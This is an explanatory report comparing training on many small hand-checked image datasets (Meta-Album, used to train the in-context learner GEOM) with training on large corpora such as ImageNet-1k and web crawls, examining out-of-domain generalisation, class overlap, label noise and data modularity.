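# Training on many small curated datasets instead of one large uncurated corpus: generalisation to new domains and modularity

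## What is being compared, and what would count as success?

A machine-learning model learns from training data, such as images or text, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers of large models usually collect as much data as they can, mostly from the web, and check it lightly or automatically. Some researchers propose training on a collection of small datasets instead, each drawn from one domain and checked by hand. A domain here is a kind of data with its own source and character, such as microscope images, legal text or computer code. Supporters expect a model trained on such a collection to handle unfamiliar domains about as well as one trained on the large corpus. They also expect developers to be able to add, replace or remove parts of the data or the model without starting over.

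Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2023) built a collection of this kind, *Meta-Album*. Its initial release has thirty image datasets, three from each of ten domains: printed characters, vehicles, manufacturing, human actions, microscopy, remote sensing (pictures from satellites or aircraft), plants, plant diseases, large animals and small animals. They looked for datasets with at least 20 classes (a class is one label, such as a species of bird) and at least 40 images per class. The images had to pass a visual inspection, and each dataset had to be neither too easy nor too hard for a baseline method. They then cropped or padded the images and resized them to the same small format. The middle-sized version, called Mini, keeps 40 images per class, or 163,200 images in total.

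The web crawl is at the other end. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages, included 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 release. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted the text of every crawl before 2023 and got 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens (the units of text that a language model processes, usually words or pieces of words). This corpus is uncurated because almost none of its data has been chosen, checked, cleaned or labelled before training.

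Few developers train on the raw crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that they generally use a filtered version, because the original is full of duplicates, stray page code, hate speech and pornography. Filtering is curation that only removes items, but many developers also add chosen sources. For example, 85.3% of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl and the rest from other sources (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Most real training sets therefore lie somewhere between a hand-checked collection and the raw crawl.

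### Why anyone would prefer one or the other

*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2025) reports training an image model on Meta-Album and gives most of the usual reasons for using small collections. People can check 163,200 images for wrong labels but could not read through 200 billion documents. A curator can notice when one category far outnumbers the others and correct the imbalance. Large models sometimes memorise private material from their training data, and such material is easier to keep out of a dataset that someone has read. If a dataset is biased or outdated, its owner can swap it for a better one. Storage and training also cost less. The forty-dataset edition of Meta-Album Mini takes up 3.9 gigabytes, compared with 370 terabytes for Li and colleagues' compressed text. That saving has to be weighed against the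 labour of the people who check the data.

One argument for a large, varied corpus is that it gives a model broad knowledge, so the model can take on many tasks without retraining for each (Barolo). Another is that its makers don't have to select data by hand, which is hard. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, point out that a good Reddit post looks nothing like a good academic paper, so a single standard of quality will misjudge one or the other. Selection may also do harm. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), given enough training, larger models did better with an unfiltered sample of the web than with any of five filtered versions.

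### How training proceeds and how researchers score it

Training often has two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on broad data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset and changes the weights to suit a particular use. In both stages the program tries to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. For a language model reading a text of $T$ tokens, the right answer is always the next token:

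$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale. A perplexity of 14 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and the score is often the percentage of correct answers.

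Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Li and colleagues list a model with 412 million parameters, trained on 8.2 billion tokens, at $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or about 26 hours on one H100 chip. They list a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, at $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or about 3,700 hours on one H100.

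The training tokens in that estimate can include repeats. One pass through a dataset is an epoch, and a developer can use a lot of compute on a small dataset by training for many epochs. Two training runs can therefore use the same amount of compute but different amounts of unique data.

### Four differences that arrive together

Replacing a web crawl with a collection like Meta-Album changes at least four things. Two are total size, meaning the number of distinct items, and quality, meaning whether labels are right, text is readable and duplicates are gone.

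The balance between domains also changes, and it is hard to judge from image counts alone. Meta-Album Mini has 40 images in every class, but its three datasets of printed characters hold 84,600 of the 163,200 images, while its three microscopy datasets hold 2,920. How much this matters depends on the mixture weights, the share of training examples drawn from each source. Braccaioli and colleagues pick a dataset at random for each training task. If every dataset is equally likely, the microscopy datasets are used as often as the printed-character datasets.

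Training programs also differ in separation, meaning whether they keep the sources apart. A program can build each training task from a single dataset or from a pool of all the datasets.

| Comparison | Total size | Quality | Balance | Separation | Possible causes of a gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked collection against raw crawl | differs | differs | differs | differs | any of the four, in any combination |
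| Raw crawl against a filtered part of it | differs | differs | usually differs | same | size, quality or balance |
| Raw crawl against a random sample of it | differs | same | same | same | size |
| One collection, kept apart against merged | same | same | same, if the mixture weights stay fixed | differs | separation |

Only the last two rows isolate a single cause. If the collection in the top row scores five points higher, better quality may have added ten points and smaller size taken away five, or balance may account for the whole difference. A tie is just as hard to interpret, since a gain and a loss can cancel out.

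Braccaioli and colleagues ran both sorts of comparison. They trained one version of their model on Meta-Album with the datasets kept separate and another with them merged, which is close to the comparison in the bottom row. They also trained a version on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes. Comparing this version with the Meta-Album ones changes size, balance and the kind of picture at once. ImageNet also has labels and a chosen list of classes, so it is a better stand-in for a large dataset than for an uncurated one.

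Differences in training can also make datasets harder to compare. Li and colleagues complain that researchers often compare datasets through models with different designs or amounts of compute, and they propose a fixed training recipe at each scale. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) similarly trained a one-billion-parameter model on each of six well-known text corpora, for about 150 billion tokens, with the same vocabulary and settings. Only the corpus varied, though corpora can differ in both quality and balance at once. Longpre and colleagues went further and trained 28 models on data altered in one respect at a time, either age, toxicity, quality or mix of domains, although filtering out low-quality pages also leaves fewer pages.

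### Three meanings of "new"

Out-of-domain generalisation is performance on a domain that supplied no training data. Researchers also use the word "new" for easier tests. For example, a model might train on 100 of the 120 dog breeds in Meta-Album's Dogs dataset and then have to tell the other 20 apart, given a few labelled examples of each. The classes are new, but the photographs come from the same source. Another model might train on Dogs and Birds and then be tested on Animals with Attributes. That dataset is new to the model, but the domain is not, because Meta-Album files all three datasets under large animals. The domain would be new only if training included no large animals.

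A model can perform very badly on a new dataset even when the domain is familiar. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in one corpus and 391,171 on those in another, although the two sets overlap. They warn that such gaps can come from how a corpus-maker prepared the text rather than from the writing itself.

The boundaries between domains are partly a convention. In Meta-Album, Ullah and colleagues separate image domains by four features: the field of application, whether the task concerns objects or textures, the scale of the image, and the input channels. It treats plants and plant diseases as two domains, so a model tested on diseased leaves may already have trained on healthy ones. Magnusson and colleagues use the labels that come with the text, such as the name of a Reddit forum or a programming language, and split 16 sources into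 546 domains. Novelty is a matter of degree, and a score on a "new" domain means little unless the reader knows which training domain was most similar to it.

### The leave-one-domain-out test and what spoils it

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, put the aim formally. Training data come from $M$ domains, each with its own distribution $P_j(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels. The goal is a function $f$ with the lowest expected loss on a test distribution $P_{te}$ that differs from all of them:

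$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The usual way to estimate this is the leave-one-domain-out test, which *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) illustrates with PACS, a set of 9,991 images in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researcher trains a model on three styles, tests it on the fourth, repeats this until each style has been used for testing, and averages the four scores. For Meta-Album the same procedure takes ten rounds, each with 27 datasets for training and three for testing. PACS has the same seven classes in every style, so the model is tested on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, whereas in Meta-Album a new domain brings new classes.

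A good score on the left-out domain need not show generalisation if test classes, documents or domains also occur in the training data. Such overlap is hard to rule out with pretrained models because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes, a researcher who starts from one brings its entire pretraining dataset into the experiment.

Yu and colleagues measured how much this can matter by taking a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and adapting it to the training domains in two ways. Linear probing adjusts only the last layer and keeps everything learned from ImageNet, while full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. If the training domains taught the model most of what it needed, fine-tuning should score higher. It did on PACS sketches, with 77.1% against 45.9%. On PACS photographs, which resemble ImageNet, linear probing scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%,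 so the three training styles had added almost nothing beyond a last layer.

The inference is indirect, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can also damage good features. But across the four PACS styles, fine-tuning helped more the further the test images were from ImageNet, as would be expected if overlap were the cause. On OfficeHome, a similar benchmark with 65 classes, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. When the team switched to a network pretrained without labels, linear probing scored 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. The team recommends pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, for tests of this kind.

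The left-out domain also leaks, more subtly, if researchers use their scores on it to choose training settings. On one benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that this raised the average score across three test domains from 74.3% to 75.5%, enough to change the ranking of closely matched methods.

Several of the central experiments add small datasets to a model that has already learned from a large corpus. For example, the image model of Braccaioli and colleagues contains a feature extractor that had already been trained on ImageNet-1k. The extractor turns a picture into numbers for later parts of the model to use. Even the version "trained on small datasets" therefore depends on more than a million other photographs. Success in such experiments would show that small datasets can complete a model's training, which is a weaker claim than that they can train a model on their own.

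### Two kinds of modularity

Data modularity means keeping datasets separate so that a developer can add, replace or drop one before or during training. Braccaioli and colleagues call their approach modular in this sense. Data modularity doesn't require small datasets. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text corpus, labels its 22 sources, so Longpre and colleagues could remove chosen ones and train again. Data modularity doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, because deleting a dataset from disk leaves its influence in the weights. The sure way to remove that influence is to train again without the data.

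A model is modular if it keeps what it learned from each dataset in separate parameters, which a developer can add or remove after training. A group of these parameters is an expert if it specialises in some inputs, here usually those from one domain, and a router selects which experts process each input. A developer can remove an expert in moments, without retraining. A strict standard for success is that the model then performs as well as before on the remaining domains, and no better on the removed domain than a model that never trained on it. Retraining without the dataset guarantees the second condition, but removing an expert may not, because the router and any other shared parameters may have learned from the same data.

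## Can thirty small image datasets match one large one on unseen domains?

Braccaioli and colleagues ran the leave-one-domain-out test on Meta-Album with a model called GEOM, and also trained the same design on ImageNet-1k for comparison. In their abstract, they report "comparable performance" for the small datasets, but the ImageNet version scored almost five points higher on a plain average.

GEOM is an in-context learner, meaning that it solves a new task from examples placed in its input, without changing its weights. Large language models pick up this ability as a side effect of pretraining on text, but GEOM is trained for it deliberately through meta-learning, in which a model practises on a long series of small tasks to learn how to learn from examples. Training runs for 300,000 steps.

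### One task from start to finish

The Flowers dataset, for example, has 102 classes. For one training task, the program picks five classes and five labelled photographs of each. These 25 photographs are the context, and the model has to classify further photographs of the same five classes, called queries. The program numbers the classes from 1 to 5 and reuses the numbers for other classes in later tasks, so the model gains little by remembering which flower a number once stood for.

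Each picture first passes through the feature extractor, a standard network called ResNet-50, which turns it into 2,048 numbers. A single-layer label encoder turns the class number into another 256. The program joins the two, so every labelled example becomes a list of 2,304 numbers. A query has no known label, and a learned placeholder fills that part of its list. With $f$ for the extractor and $g$ for the label encoder, the input for a query image $x_q$ is

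$$S_q = \big((f(x_1), g(y_1)),\; \dots,\; (f(x_{25}), g(y_{25})),\; f(x_q)\big)$$

This sequence of 26 items goes into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each of its eight layers, every item can draw on information from every other item. A language model usually processes text in causal order, so that each token draws only on earlier ones. GEOM's transformer has no such order, and shuffling the 25 examples makes no difference to the answer. A last layer reads the output at the query's position and gives a probability for each of the five classes. Training minimises the average loss over the $Q$ queries of a task, and over tasks:

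$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} -\ln p_{\theta,\phi}(y_q \mid S_q)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights in the transformer and its last layer, and $\phi$ is the set in the label encoder. The formula omits the extractor's weights because they stay frozen after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 5$, about 1.61, and an accuracy of 20%.

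GEOM's design builds on *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023), which also joins a frozen, pretrained image encoder to a non-causal transformer. That model uses a fixed set of label vectors, equally long and as far apart as possible, while GEOM learns its own. In both, testing works like training except that no weights change. For GEOM, the five test classes come from the domain left out of training.

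### Three ways to fill the training tasks

The three main versions of GEOM differ only in where the training tasks come from. In the separate version, all five classes in a task come from one Meta-Album dataset, so a task might be to distinguish five types of flower or aircraft. The merged version uses the same images, but a task can mix classes from different datasets and domains, such as satellite images, dogs and printed letters. The ImageNet version draws its tasks from ImageNet-1k, which has about eight times as many images as Meta-Album Mini.

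The table gives the mean accuracy over the three test datasets in each left-out domain. These means, and the averages in the last row, were calculated for this report from Braccaioli and colleagues' scores on the individual datasets. The last column is the sum of their counts of Meta-Album classes that also occur in ImageNet-1k.

| Left-out domain | Separate | Merged | ImageNet-1k | Classes also in ImageNet-1k |
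|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 70.9 | 68.0 | 94.9 | 186 of 485 |
| Small animals | 62.0 | 61.2 | 64.1 | 0 of 292 (exact names only) |
| Plants | 55.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 | 1 of 152 |
| Plant diseases | 74.7 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 5 of 90 |
| Microscopy | 47.2 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 0 of 73 (exact names only) |
| Remote sensing | 73.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 47 of 128 |
| Vehicles | 45.4 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 9 of 243 |
| Manufacturing | 72.3 | 71.7 | 82.4 | 36 of 361 |
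| Human actions | 60.7 | 61.9 | 79.6 | 41 of 141 |
| Printed characters | 32.1 | 32.6 | 34.2 | not counted |
| All thirty datasets | 59.5 | 58.7 | 64.2 | |

The separate version scores higher than the ImageNet version on 13 of the 30 datasets and lower on 17, but some of these differences are tiny. Each score is a mean of three runs with a ± figure. On a stricter count that includes only gaps larger than the two ± figures added together, the separate version leads on 8 datasets and the ImageNet version leads on 16. The other 6, which include all three remote-sensing datasets, are too close to call.

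The gaps behind the average also vary widely between datasets. The ImageNet version leads by 35 points on Dogs (98.5% against 63.0%), while the separate version's largest lead is 11 points, on PlantVillage (78.4% against 67.5%). No version scores above 32% on two of the three microscopy datasets, and scores on printed characters range from 27% to 42%, so good generalisation to a new domain is not guaranteed, whatever the training data.

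### Keeping datasets apart or merging them

The separate version appears to have a small but real advantage over the merged one. It leads by 0.7 points on average, scoring higher on 19 datasets, lower on 10 and the same on one. A good part of that lead comes from Animals with Attributes (76.2% against 68.4%), and without this dataset the average lead is 0.5 points. Braccaioli and colleagues also ran the test with a single labelled example per class. In that test, the separate version averages 46.1% against 45.1% for the merged version and leads on 24 of the 30 datasets.

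The separate version's advantage might come from training on tasks like the test tasks, rather than from better general learning. Every test task above draws its five classes from one dataset, and only the separate version trained this way. The team therefore built test tasks that mix datasets and domains. On these, the merged version leads in nine of the ten rounds, with an average of 94.4% against 93.4%.

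They call this advantage negligible, but it is slightly larger than the 0.7-point lead on the main test, which they count in the separate version's favour. Because the scores are so high, it also means about 14% fewer errors. Each version does slightly better on the tasks it was trained on.

The mixed tasks provide little evidence about unseen domains, because in each round the team removed the named domain from the test as well as from training. All the test pictures therefore come from domains the model was trained on. The tasks are also easy, because a flower is simpler to tell from a truck than from another flower. Both versions score highest when printed characters are left out, at 98.9% for the separate version and 98.7% for the merged one. Braccaioli and colleagues suggest that this very large domain may bias the model when it is present. A simpler explanation is that characters are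 the hardest pictures to classify, so leaving them out makes the test easier.

A near-tie is good enough for a developer who wants modular data. Keeping the datasets separate reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, and generalisation doesn't require a merged pool.

### Does overlap explain ImageNet's lead?

Braccaioli and colleagues explain the ImageNet version's lead differently across domains. For large animals and human actions, they attribute it to overlap, since ImageNet-1k contains many of the same classes and the model can rely on memory instead of generalising. They measured overlap by looking for identical class names, then using CLIP, a model that relates text to images, to find names with similar meanings. They skipped the CLIP step for microscopy, printed characters and small animals, whose labels are often Latin names.

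The Dogs dataset fits the explanation. All 120 of its breeds occur in ImageNet-1k, and the ImageNet version has its largest lead there. In Animals with Attributes, 37 of 50 classes overlap, and the lead is 20 points. The three human-action datasets have overlaps of 26% to 36% and leads of 14 to 27 points.

On other datasets, class overlap with ImageNet matches the ImageNet version's lead less closely. The paper's text puts the overlap above 50% for all the large-animal datasets, but its count for Birds is 29 of 315 classes, or 9%, and the ImageNet version still leads there by 17 points. The ImageNet version also leads by 15 points on Cars and by 12 on a collection of textures filed under manufacturing, though neither has any overlapping classes. The three remote-sensing datasets have overlaps of 32% to 44%, as high as those for human actions, yet the ImageNet version is slightly behind on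 all of them.

Across the 21 datasets that went through both steps, the correlation between overlap and the ImageNet version's lead is about 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Without Dogs, it falls to about 0.42. Overlap therefore seems to be part of the explanation, and probably a large part for dogs. But matching names is a crude way to measure overlap, because a label for one make and model of car will match nothing in a dataset that just has photographs of cars, even though a model can learn a lot about cars from those photographs.

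The Dogs result is also puzzling because the separate version uses the same frozen extractor as the ImageNet version, and that extractor learned to distinguish all 120 breeds during pretraining. The 2,048 numbers it outputs should already contain the information needed to tell the breeds apart. A score of 63% suggests that the transformer, after training on other domains, uses that information poorly. The 35-point gap therefore mostly reflects how well the two transformers use the same features, and both versions benefit from ImageNet pretraining.

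For remote sensing, Braccaioli and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's ground-level photographs look too different from overhead images for memory of them to help. For manufacturing, whose three datasets consist of textures, they propose that the tasks depend on low-level features such as fine surface patterns, which a model learns better from more images. As evidence, they cite the Extended edition of Meta-Album, which has 1.38 million images. Training on it raised the three manufacturing scores from 73.1%, 56.3% and 87.4% to 92.1%, 61.6% and 96.9%.

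But the Extended edition has no printed characters. Switching to it removed more than half of the original training images while adding new ones, and the test images also came from larger editions of the datasets. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

### Training without labels

The team also trained a version called GEOM-U without any class labels, following a method named CAMeLU from *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning* (2024). The program picks five images at random from one dataset and treats each as a class of its own. It makes five altered copies of each image, and these 25 copies are the context. To make a query, it alters one of the five images again and blends in another picture $z$ from the same dataset:

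$$x_q = \lambda z + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{x}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 0.5$$

Since $\lambda$ stays below one half, the altered image $\tilde{x}$ makes up most of the blend, so its number is the correct answer. At test time the model gets ordinary tasks with real labels in the context. GEOM-U trains on Meta-Album, again with one domain left out. Braccaioli and colleagues compare it with CAMeLU trained on ImageNet-1k without labels.

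Training on the small datasets gives better results here. GEOM-U averages 69.6%, compared with 67.9% for CAMeLU, and scores higher on 24 of the 30 datasets. According to the paper, GEOM-U falls behind only on large animals, but the full results show that it also trails by 1.3 to 2.6 points on one texture dataset and two human-action datasets.

The authors credit the variety of the domains. They add that small datasets often put two images of the same real class into one task, which forces the model to make finer distinctions. This second reason can apply to only some of the tasks. When five images come from a dataset with 19 classes, at least two share a class about 43% of the time. For the character datasets, which have just over 700 classes each, the figure is about 1.4%. These datasets supply more than half of the training tasks in nine of the ten rounds.

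On all thirty datasets, GEOM-U beats the version trained with labels, by ten points on average. This result is more surprising, but the paper barely mentions it. Both versions trained on Meta-Album Mini, yet GEOM-U scores 97.5% on the texture collection where the labelled version scored 73.1%. That counts against the idea that Meta-Album Mini has too few images for textures. On Dogs, GEOM-U scores 78.4% and the labelled version 63.0%, so GEOM-U also makes better use of the breed information in the extractor's features.

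*Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning* reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with CAMeLU outperforming its labelled counterpart on birds, aircraft and a broad set of wildlife photographs. The paper suggests that creating tasks from altered images works as a kind of data augmentation. The labelled version of GEOM has a fixed stock of images and classes, and its validation accuracy on Meta-Album Mini peaks within the first 200 of 600 training epochs and then declines. Continually generating new alterations may prevent some of that decline. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two methods differ in how they build tasks as well as in whether they use labels.

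An experiment with wrong labels gives a related result. Braccaioli and colleagues mislabelled some of the 25 context examples during training, then tested the model with correct labels on new classes from familiar datasets. The plain averages over the thirty datasets are:

- 70.9% with all training labels correct
- 71.2% with 2 of the 25 wrong
- 70.7% with 6 wrong
- 64.4% with 12 wrong

So in this setting, a quarter of the training labels could be wrong with almost no effect on the finished model, even though correct labels are one of the main benefits of checking data by hand. Wrong labels in the test task matter more. When 6 of 25 are wrong there, a model trained on clean data drops from 70.9% to 64.8%. The small effect of wrong training labels weakens the argument that small datasets generalise well because their labels are clean. It does not show that curation is useless, because GEOM-U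 still benefits from someone having chosen the thirty datasets, removed bad images and kept the domains apart.

### How much the pretrained extractor contributes

Every score so far used an extractor already trained on ImageNet-1k with labels. This includes the scores for GEOM-U, which goes without labels only in its second stage. To check whether the comparison depended on the choice of extractor, Braccaioli and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with CLIP's image encoder and report similar relative performance. But CLIP was also trained on a large corpus of images and captions from the web, so these results still depend on large-scale data.

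The results with CLIP are also less similar than the paper suggests. The separate version averages 58.3% and the ImageNet version 65.6%, which widens the gap from 4.7 points to 7.3. The separate version leads on 11 datasets instead of 13. The next table shows the lead, in points, of training on Meta-Album over training on ImageNet-1k in each domain. A minus sign means that ImageNet training does better.

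| Left-out domain | With labels, ResNet-50 | With labels, CLIP | Without labels (GEOM-U against CAMeLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | −24.0 | −20.5 | −11.2 |
| Small animals | −2.1 | −3.1 | +3.5 |
| Plants | +2.2 | +1.2 | +6.6 |
| Plant diseases | +9.7 | +7.8 | +6.1 |
| Microscopy | +2.7 | +6.9 | +0.5 |
| Remote sensing | +1.8 | −10.1 | +0.6 |
| Vehicles | −6.6 | −13.4 | +5.0 |
| Manufacturing | −10.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
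| Human actions | −18.9 | −37.9 | −1.2 |
| Printed characters | −2.1 | −4.3 | +7.1 |
| All thirty datasets | −4.7 | −7.3 | +1.7 |

The results with CLIP count against two of the paper's explanations. ImageNet training leads by ten points in remote sensing, which would be unexpected if it prepared a model poorly for overhead pictures. The separate version is level in manufacturing, where it should still be behind if the domain needed more images than Meta-Album Mini has. Both explanations may have more to do with how one transformer interacts with one extractor than with the domains.

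The small datasets do better in all three columns only on plants, plant diseases and microscopy. ImageNet-1k has almost no matching classes in these domains, as far as anyone checked, and they are the experiment's best evidence for a varied collection. Plant diseases is a slightly less strict test of an unseen domain, because the training data for that round still included plants.

Changing the extractor affects some scores far more than changing the training data usually does. When CLIP replaces ResNet-50, the separate version's score falls from 79.4% to 46.0% on bacteria and from 78.4% to 45.3% on PlantVillage, but rises from 42.4% to 74.3% on Cars.

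The closest test of training without a pretrained extractor is a side experiment in which the model received the datasets one after another and was then tested on new classes from each. Average accuracy was 67.4% with the pretrained extractor and Meta-Album's own domain order, and 34.1% when the extractor was trained from scratch along with the rest of the model. In the from-scratch run, accuracy on all three character datasets was within one percentage point of the 20% expected from guessing.

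Braccaioli and colleagues note that the design or the training time would need to be thoroughly revised for this setting, so 34.1% is not an upper limit on what a model can learn from the small datasets. But the result does mean that the reported scores depend heavily on the earlier training with ImageNet. Because the test used familiar datasets, there is no result for an extractor trained only on the collection and tested on an unseen domain.

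The published comparisons don't include a simple control that would help separate the extractor's contribution from that of the small datasets. The control would average the extractor's features over the five examples of each class and assign a query to the class with the nearest average, with no transformer and no Meta-Album training. If it scored 60% on the thirty datasets, the small collection would have added little to what the extractor provided.

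### A collection dominated by printed characters

GEOM's program doesn't give the datasets equal turns. It picks a dataset $D_a$ with a probability proportional to its number of images:

$$p(D_a) = \frac{|D_a|}{\sum_b |D_b|}$$

The three character datasets hold 52% of the images. In the nine of ten rounds where another domain was left out for testing, their share rose to between 53% and 59%, depending on the size of that domain, so more than half of the model's training was in telling characters apart. Microscopy supplies about 2% of the tasks.

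These images also don't fit well with the idea of carefully gathered small datasets, because they are synthetic data of a single kind and make up over half of the curated collection. Ullah and colleagues generated them with OmniPrint, a program that draws characters directly at the required size. The labels are therefore correct by construction, and anyone could easily produce more images.

This imbalance could bias the comparison in either direction. If training on characters helps little with photographs, fewer than half of the separate version's training tasks contributed much to its scores, and a more even mixture might do better. But characters also make up over half of the collection's 4,080 classes, and having many classes may itself help. Either way, the scores apply only to this mixture and don't show how a balanced mix of the ten domains would perform.

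The left-out domains also differ in how unfamiliar they are. Braccaioli and colleagues measured the distance between datasets by how much one set of image features and labels must change to match another. Birds is 1.2 from PlantNet, a plant dataset, 1.3 from Dogs and 1.4 from Animals with Attributes. So when the large-animal datasets are removed from training, PlantNet remains, and it is at least as similar to Birds as Dogs and Animals with Attributes are. Bacteria is a harder test because the nearest dataset outside microscopy is 20.7 away. The separate version scores 79.4% there and the ImageNet version 71.8%, but the drop to 46.0% with CLIP shows how much that success depends on ResNet-50's features.

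The way the team chose the final model could have raised all the scores a little. They kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy on 50,000 new tasks, which they describe as coming from the test parts of the datasets. In the leave-one-domain-out rounds they didn't split the datasets, and the only test data belonged to the left-out domain. It is unclear whether they used that data to choose the checkpoint. If they did, the scores are somewhat too high, as Yu and colleagues found when they allowed this on another benchmark. The comparison between versions would probably be less affected, if they all had the same advantage.

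### What "comparable performance" can mean

GEOM's extractor was pretrained on ImageNet, so the version trained on small datasets used roughly 1.4 million distinct images in total, more than the ImageNet version. The result therefore doesn't show that 163,200 images can replace 1.28 million. The pretraining also affects the storage, cost and privacy comparisons. A developer who builds GEOM can inspect and replace the Meta-Album datasets, but has no such control over what the extractor learned from ImageNet.

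The labelled versions are not equal on average either. The 4.7-point gap shrinks to 0.6 if large animals and human actions are excluded because they overlap with ImageNet. If manufacturing is excluded too, the separate version leads by 0.8. There is a fair case for discounting Dogs, because all its test classes were in the training data. The case for dropping whole domains is weaker, especially after seeing the scores, because overlap elsewhere only partly accounts for those scores.

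The best-supported claim is about the second stage of training. If the extractor has already been trained extensively on images, a transformer can learn to classify from a few examples about as well by training on small datasets as on ImageNet-1k. Training on the small datasets gives better results on plants, plant diseases and microscopy, but worse results on the animals and human activities that ImageNet covers well. Without labels, it gives slightly better results overall. Testing whether small datasets could replace the large one altogether would require training the extractor on them too, then repeating the leave-one-domain-out test.

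## Do more domains help more than more examples?

Researchers can extend a small collection by adding a new domain, another dataset from a domain it already covers, more classes, or more images of existing classes. Experiments with GEOM suggest that new datasets and classes help more than extra images of existing classes. The evidence about new domains is weaker, because experiments that vary the number of domains usually vary the number of images too.

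### From nine training datasets to twenty-seven

Meta-Album came out in three releases, each with one dataset from every domain. Braccaioli and colleagues used the releases to repeat their leave-one-domain-out test with less data. They excluded the test domain each time and trained GEOM on the first release (9 datasets), the first two (18) and all three (27). On Birds, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 62.7% to 73.3%. The table averages the three test datasets in each domain.

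| Left-out domain | 9 datasets | 18 datasets | 27 datasets | Gain from 9 to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 52.5 | 62.6 | 70.9 | 18.4 |
| Human actions | 52.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 | 8.6 |
| Remote sensing | 65.6 | 67.2 | 73.5 | 7.9 |
| Plants | 48.1 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 7.8 |
| Vehicles | 40.7 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 4.8 |
| Plant diseases | 70.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 4.6 |
| Small animals | 57.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 4.5 |
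| Microscopy | 44.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Manufacturing | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 1.4 |
| Printed characters | 31.0 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 1.1 |
| All thirty datasets | 53.3 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 6.2 |

The overall average rises by about three points at each step, with no sign of levelling off. Of the 30 test datasets, 29 score higher with 27 training datasets than with 9. The exception is a texture dataset, whose score falls from 74.4% to 73.1%.

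But every one of these runs trains on nine domains. The number of datasets per domain grows, and the numbers of classes and images grow with it. With large animals left out, the training data go from 53,720 images to 94,880 and then 143,800. Mini has 40 images per class, so the classes rise in proportion, from 1,343 to 3,595. The improvement could come from more sources, more classes or more images. To find out whether domains matter, someone would have to compare nine datasets from three domains with nine datasets from nine domains, using equal numbers of classes and images, and the paper doesn't make this comparison.

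According to the paper, the gains in microscopy, manufacturing and printed characters are small because these tasks rely on low-level features and need more images per class. The paper gives the same explanation for ImageNet's lead in manufacturing. The Extended edition can be used to test this explanation for microscopy and manufacturing.

### More classes or more images per class?

Meta-Album comes in three sizes. Micro has about 20 classes per dataset and 40 images per class. Mini also has 40 images per class but includes every class, and Extended includes all the available images. Braccaioli and colleagues trained GEOM on each size, leaving out printed characters because Extended has none. They tested it on six datasets from outside the collection: CIFAR-fs (small pictures of everyday things), CUB (birds), Aircraft (aeroplanes), Meta-iNat (wild plants and animals), EuroSat (satellite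 images) and ISIC (photographs of skin lesions).

| Training data | Classes | Images | CIFAR-fs | CUB | Aircraft | Meta-iNat | EuroSat | ISIC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | about 540 | about 21,500 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 29.3 | 58.4 | 63.7 | 25.7 | 49.9 |
| Mini | 1,965 | 78,600 | 79.0 | 88.9 | 39.7 | 74.1 | 78.4 | 31.4 | 65.3 |
| Extended | 1,992 | 1,384,616 | 76.3 | 90.4 | 40.9 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 |
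| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 38.2 | 76.1 | 56.7 | 27.9 | 60.6 |

Going from Micro to Mini multiplies both classes and images by about 3.6 and adds 15 points. Going from Mini to Extended multiplies the images by nearly 18, with almost no new classes, and adds 0.4 points. (The paper gives this second increase as about fivefold, but its own counts give the larger figure when the character images are excluded.) If the gain depended on the total number of images, the second step should have helped more than the first. So the paper's conclusion that class variety matters more than images per class looks sound for this model.

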